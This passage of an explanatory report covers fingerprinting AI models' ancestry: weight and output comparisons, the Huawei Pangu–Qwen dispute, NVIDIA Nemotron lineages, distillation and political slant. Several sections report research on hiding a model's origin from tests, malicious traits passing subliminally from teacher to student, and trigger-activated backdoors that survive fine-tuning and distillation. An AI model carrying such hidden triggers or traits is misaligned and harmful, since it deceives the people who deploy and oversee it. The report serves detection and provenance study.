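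Weight tests also have practical limits. Thakur and Khoury's method requires two models with the same number of layers and the same width, and it can't tell parent from child. A determined developer may also be able to hide a model's origin, and might accept the resulting loss in performance. In an attack on one very small network, Thakur and Khoury lowered the score to the threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance. Pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

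Merged models can be traced to their parents. A merge is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so any sample of its weights is roughly the same weighted average of the corresponding samples from the parents. Bin Adil and Aamir used this to estimate the proportions of one merge as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, where its author had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the investigator has to supply a list of likely parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions.

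### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

The best-known contested test concerns Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights that Huawei released on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers have several alternative blocks and use only a few for each token. A developer can make such a model through a shortcut called upcycling, which involves copying an ordinary model's blocks several times and training the result further.

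In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compared models using the four attention matrices in each layer, which control how a model relates tokens to one another. They calculated the standard deviation, or spread, of the weights in each matrix and plotted it from the first layer to the last. They then calculated how closely the curves of two models rose and fell together. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

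Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged following common open-source practices in some of its code and said it had marked the licences properly.

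That admission matters because the accusers had also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports. The notice shows that Huawei reused code but, as in the South Korean dispute, it isn't evidence that the company reused weights.

The correlation is harder to dismiss, but it is a crude measure. It reduces the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B to 192 numbers. Two developers who use similar designs and training methods could get similar curves without sharing any weights. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 between different Qwen models, many of which Alibaba probably pretrained separately.

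Later tests of the method had mixed results. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, it classified 99.6% of model pairs correctly. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested it on a different set of more than 110 pairs in *Who Built This Model?*. It always gave high scores to models with a common base, but its scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series. One would therefore expect a high score if Huawei had started from Qwen, but a similar training recipe might also produce one.

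The evidence makes it a serious possibility that Pangu descends from Qwen, but a single summary statistic isn't enough to reject Huawei's denial. Huawei has published Pangu's weights, so outsiders can compare them with Qwen's more directly. Bin Adil and Aamir say the dispute was one reason they built modelDNA. They note that people argued over the figure of 0.927 for days before seeing it next to the scores of unrelated models. Their tool prints the range of those scores beside every result.

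### A test that compares answers

If the weights are secret, a tester can only compare what the models produce. TokenPrint, the method of Wu and colleagues, gives each model 250 unfinished sentences such as "The capital of France is". It records the 20 tokens that the model considers most likely to come next, as read from a layer near the end of the network. For each sentence it compares two models' sets of tokens, A and B, by their Jaccard overlap, the same measure that researchers use to find near-duplicate web pages:

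J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two models' sets of 20 tokens have 10 in common, the sets together contain 30 different tokens, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The final score is the average over all 250 sentences.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 32 open-weight models whose relationships are documented. Models that split text in similar ways share some common tokens whatever the question, so they also calculated a corrected score. They estimated this background overlap by comparing one model's answer to a question with another model's answer to a different question, then subtracted it.

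| Relationship | Pairs | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

A score of 0.48 corresponds to roughly 13 shared tokens out of 20, and 0.22 to about 7.

The order of the top two rows means little, although it is surprising that models with the same data scored above models with the same weights. Each row is an average of three pairs, and the correction nearly closes the gap. The three fine-tuned models are also unusual because all are DeepSeek's R1 distillations, which DeepSeek had trained heavily on another model's answers. They scored 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29, while Qwen2.5-32B and Alibaba's own instruction-following version of it scored 0.81.

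A high score doesn't show whether two models share weights or only training text. Wu and colleagues found the effect of shared text again in models that other groups had trained on the same public dataset, including one with a different tokeniser and one with a different kind of architecture. But American and Chinese developers filter and mix their own corpora, so their models should score lower than these, which were trained on identical data.

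The sample of 32 models is also small and lopsided. Half are Qwen models or their descendants, the largest has 32 billion weights, and none is a leading closed model. The scores are rough guides for this group, and an investigator could not use them as thresholds for GPT or Claude.

TokenPrint is better at suggesting candidates than at proving descent. Among 33 candidates, it ranked the true base first for one of five R1 distillations and second for the other four. For the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama, the top two candidates were both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, so the model's answers still pointed to its American parent after DeepSeek's training.

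### Can answers reveal a teacher?

Output tests might help check the accusations of distillation against Chinese companies. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on DeepSeek-V3, which they could query only through its online service. They sampled the first token of its answers 24 times per question and measured how often other models gave the same top answer.

The distilled Llama agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of questions, compared with 69% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. This suggests that training on DeepSeek's text made its answers more like DeepSeek's. But Alibaba's Qwen3 models agreed on 86% and the Chinese model InternLM on 85%, although neither is one of DeepSeek's distilled models. As a group, the distilled models did not stand out from other models made by Chinese laboratories.

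The pull can therefore be detected only by comparing the model with a version from before the distillation. Investigating whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers would require a copy of K3 from before any such training, which probably only Moonshot has. Resemblance between K3 and Claude would prove very little on its own, as would the models' confused statements about their own names.

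### Two tests of NVIDIA's Nemotron

Combining a weight test with an output test gives more information than either alone. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies both to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, a good case because NVIDIA documents their parents. The researchers work for Cisco and VAIL, the companies that developed the tests, so they have products to promote.

The Nemotron name covers several lineages. Of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, 27 were built on Qwen weights, nine on Llama weights and ten on NVIDIA's own. One model in Cisco's catalogue, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, descends from DeepSeek's distilled version of a Qwen model, which might bring it under the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban. NVIDIA's agreement to supply the classified networks therefore doesn't by itself exclude Chinese weights, and a buyer would have to check the particular model.

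For each Nemotron model, the researchers looked up its closest relatives in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models:

| Starting weights | Qwen share, output test | Qwen share, weight test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA's own | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Share expected by chance | 14.9% | 12.0% |

The models that NVIDIA pretrained itself, shown in the middle row, are no closer to Qwen in their weights than chance would predict, but they are somewhat closer in their behaviour. This would be expected if they had learned from text written by Qwen, as Nemotron 3 did. Chang and colleagues consider this explanation possible but can't separate it from differences between the two catalogues or from chance. Their caution is reasonable because the row contains only about ten models.

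### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A descendant can inherit more than its training text appears to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed the model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

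More harmful traits also passed from teacher to student this way. A model that had become malicious after training on insecure code wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. A student trained on the filtered solutions gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the team reports started from the same initial weights.

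A little algebra explains why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and a small change d to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step to reduce this difference changes the student's weights by

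s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = η|Jd|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, even if the input is a list of numbers that has nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, its own J replaces one of the two in the formula, and the guarantee disappears. The result gives only the direction of the change, so experiments have to show how strong it is.

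This is fairly reassuring for the American and Chinese cases. Models built on Llama and Qwen were trained on R1's answers, and Nemotron 3, which NVIDIA pretrained itself, was trained on text from Qwen. In the alleged campaigns, Claude's answers went to companies that build their own base models. In each case the teacher and student had different bases, so hidden traits are unlikely to have passed through unrelated text, though openly expressed opinions and mistakes still can.

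The risk is greater when both models belong to the same family. For example, a contractor might fine-tune a Qwen model on text generated by another fine-tuned copy of the same model. Filtering that text for phrases such as "our party", as NVIDIA did with its own data, might miss a trait that no individual sentence expresses.

### Shared mistakes without shared ancestors

Kim and colleagues' 71-model comparison was part of a study of more than 350 models. The study used two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. Two models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they shared a developer or an architecture, but large, accurate models often made the same mistakes even when they shared neither.

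Weak models get many easy questions wrong, more or less at random, while strong models mainly miss the hard ones. Hard questions often have one especially plausible wrong answer, which two strong models are both likely to choose. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong.

The 2026 results are consistent with the study, although none repeats it exactly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found highly correlated forecasting errors among models from three different American companies. Wu and colleagues separated the effects of lineage and accuracy in their 32 models, measuring how similar the models' predictions were and not just their shared mistakes. With each factor adjusted for the other, belonging to the same lineage raised the corrected similarity score by about 0.10, and each gap of ten percentage points in factual accuracy lowered it by about 0.024.

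Separate weights therefore only partly protect two governments from making the same misjudgement. The similarity also depends on the subject. On questions in Chinese, Qwen models resembled one another about six times as much as they resembled Llama, but on computer code the figure was less than twice as much. An American and a Chinese system may therefore agree on how to write a program but differ on questions about China.

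### Does fine-tuning remove a political slant?

Refusals are easy to remove. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to answer questions censored in China. Perplexity trained it with some 40,000 prompts on about 300 sensitive topics, and reported that the model answered such questions without evasion and did about as well as R1 on reasoning tests. This result is consistent with the House committees' estimate that cheap retraining could strip most safety refusals from Zhipu's model.

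A slant that affects how a model weighs evidence may be harder to remove. Feng and colleagues showed this with older, smaller models in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They trained copies of one model further on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media, then fine-tuned all of them to detect hate speech and misinformation. The slant survived the fine-tuning, and each model was stricter about false claims from sources on the opposite political side. An intelligence analyst might never notice such a bias, because the model doesn't refuse anything or state an opinion.

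The two results are compatible because Perplexity trained directly against the behaviour it wanted to remove, while Feng and colleagues fine-tuned for a different task and did not target the slant. Most military fine-tuning is more like theirs. Training a model on staff procedures is unlikely to remove a slant on Taiwan. Fortier and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to amplify existing tendencies, which suggests that some slants could even become stronger.

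Deliberately planted behaviour can be even harder to remove. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave only after a particular trigger. The behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training designed to expose it. In another study, a specially built backdoor passed from a teacher model to its student through distillation. These experiments show that such a flaw could remain after a model changes owner, but they are not evidence that any American or Chinese developer has planted one.

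### Testing a classified system

A government could run most of these tests on its own systems without much difficulty. modelDNA reads only 100–300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. A technician could copy the public weights of Llama, Qwen and other candidates onto an isolated network, run the comparison there and release only the result. The technician would need the weight files of the model being tested and a set of unrelated models for baseline scores.

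Ancestry is harder to check when models are closed. To check whether a classified system descends from GPT, the agency running it would need OpenAI's secret weights, or OpenAI would need the agency's. The two could instead run the test together on a machine that both trust and keep only the score.

Output tests require less access, but the tester must be able to send the model a few hundred questions and see its raw answers. Filters, hidden instructions and attached documents could distort the result. To identify a teacher model, the tester would also want a copy of the model from before the suspected distillation. Even then, an honest list of teacher models from the supplier would be more informative than any current test.

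None of this helps much with a rival's systems. American analysts can't question a PLA model on an isolated network, and the PLA won't hand over its weights. The most plausible exception is captured equipment. A drone that runs a small language model on board carries the model's weight files, and unless the makers encrypted them well, whoever recovers the drone could compare them with every published open-weight model.
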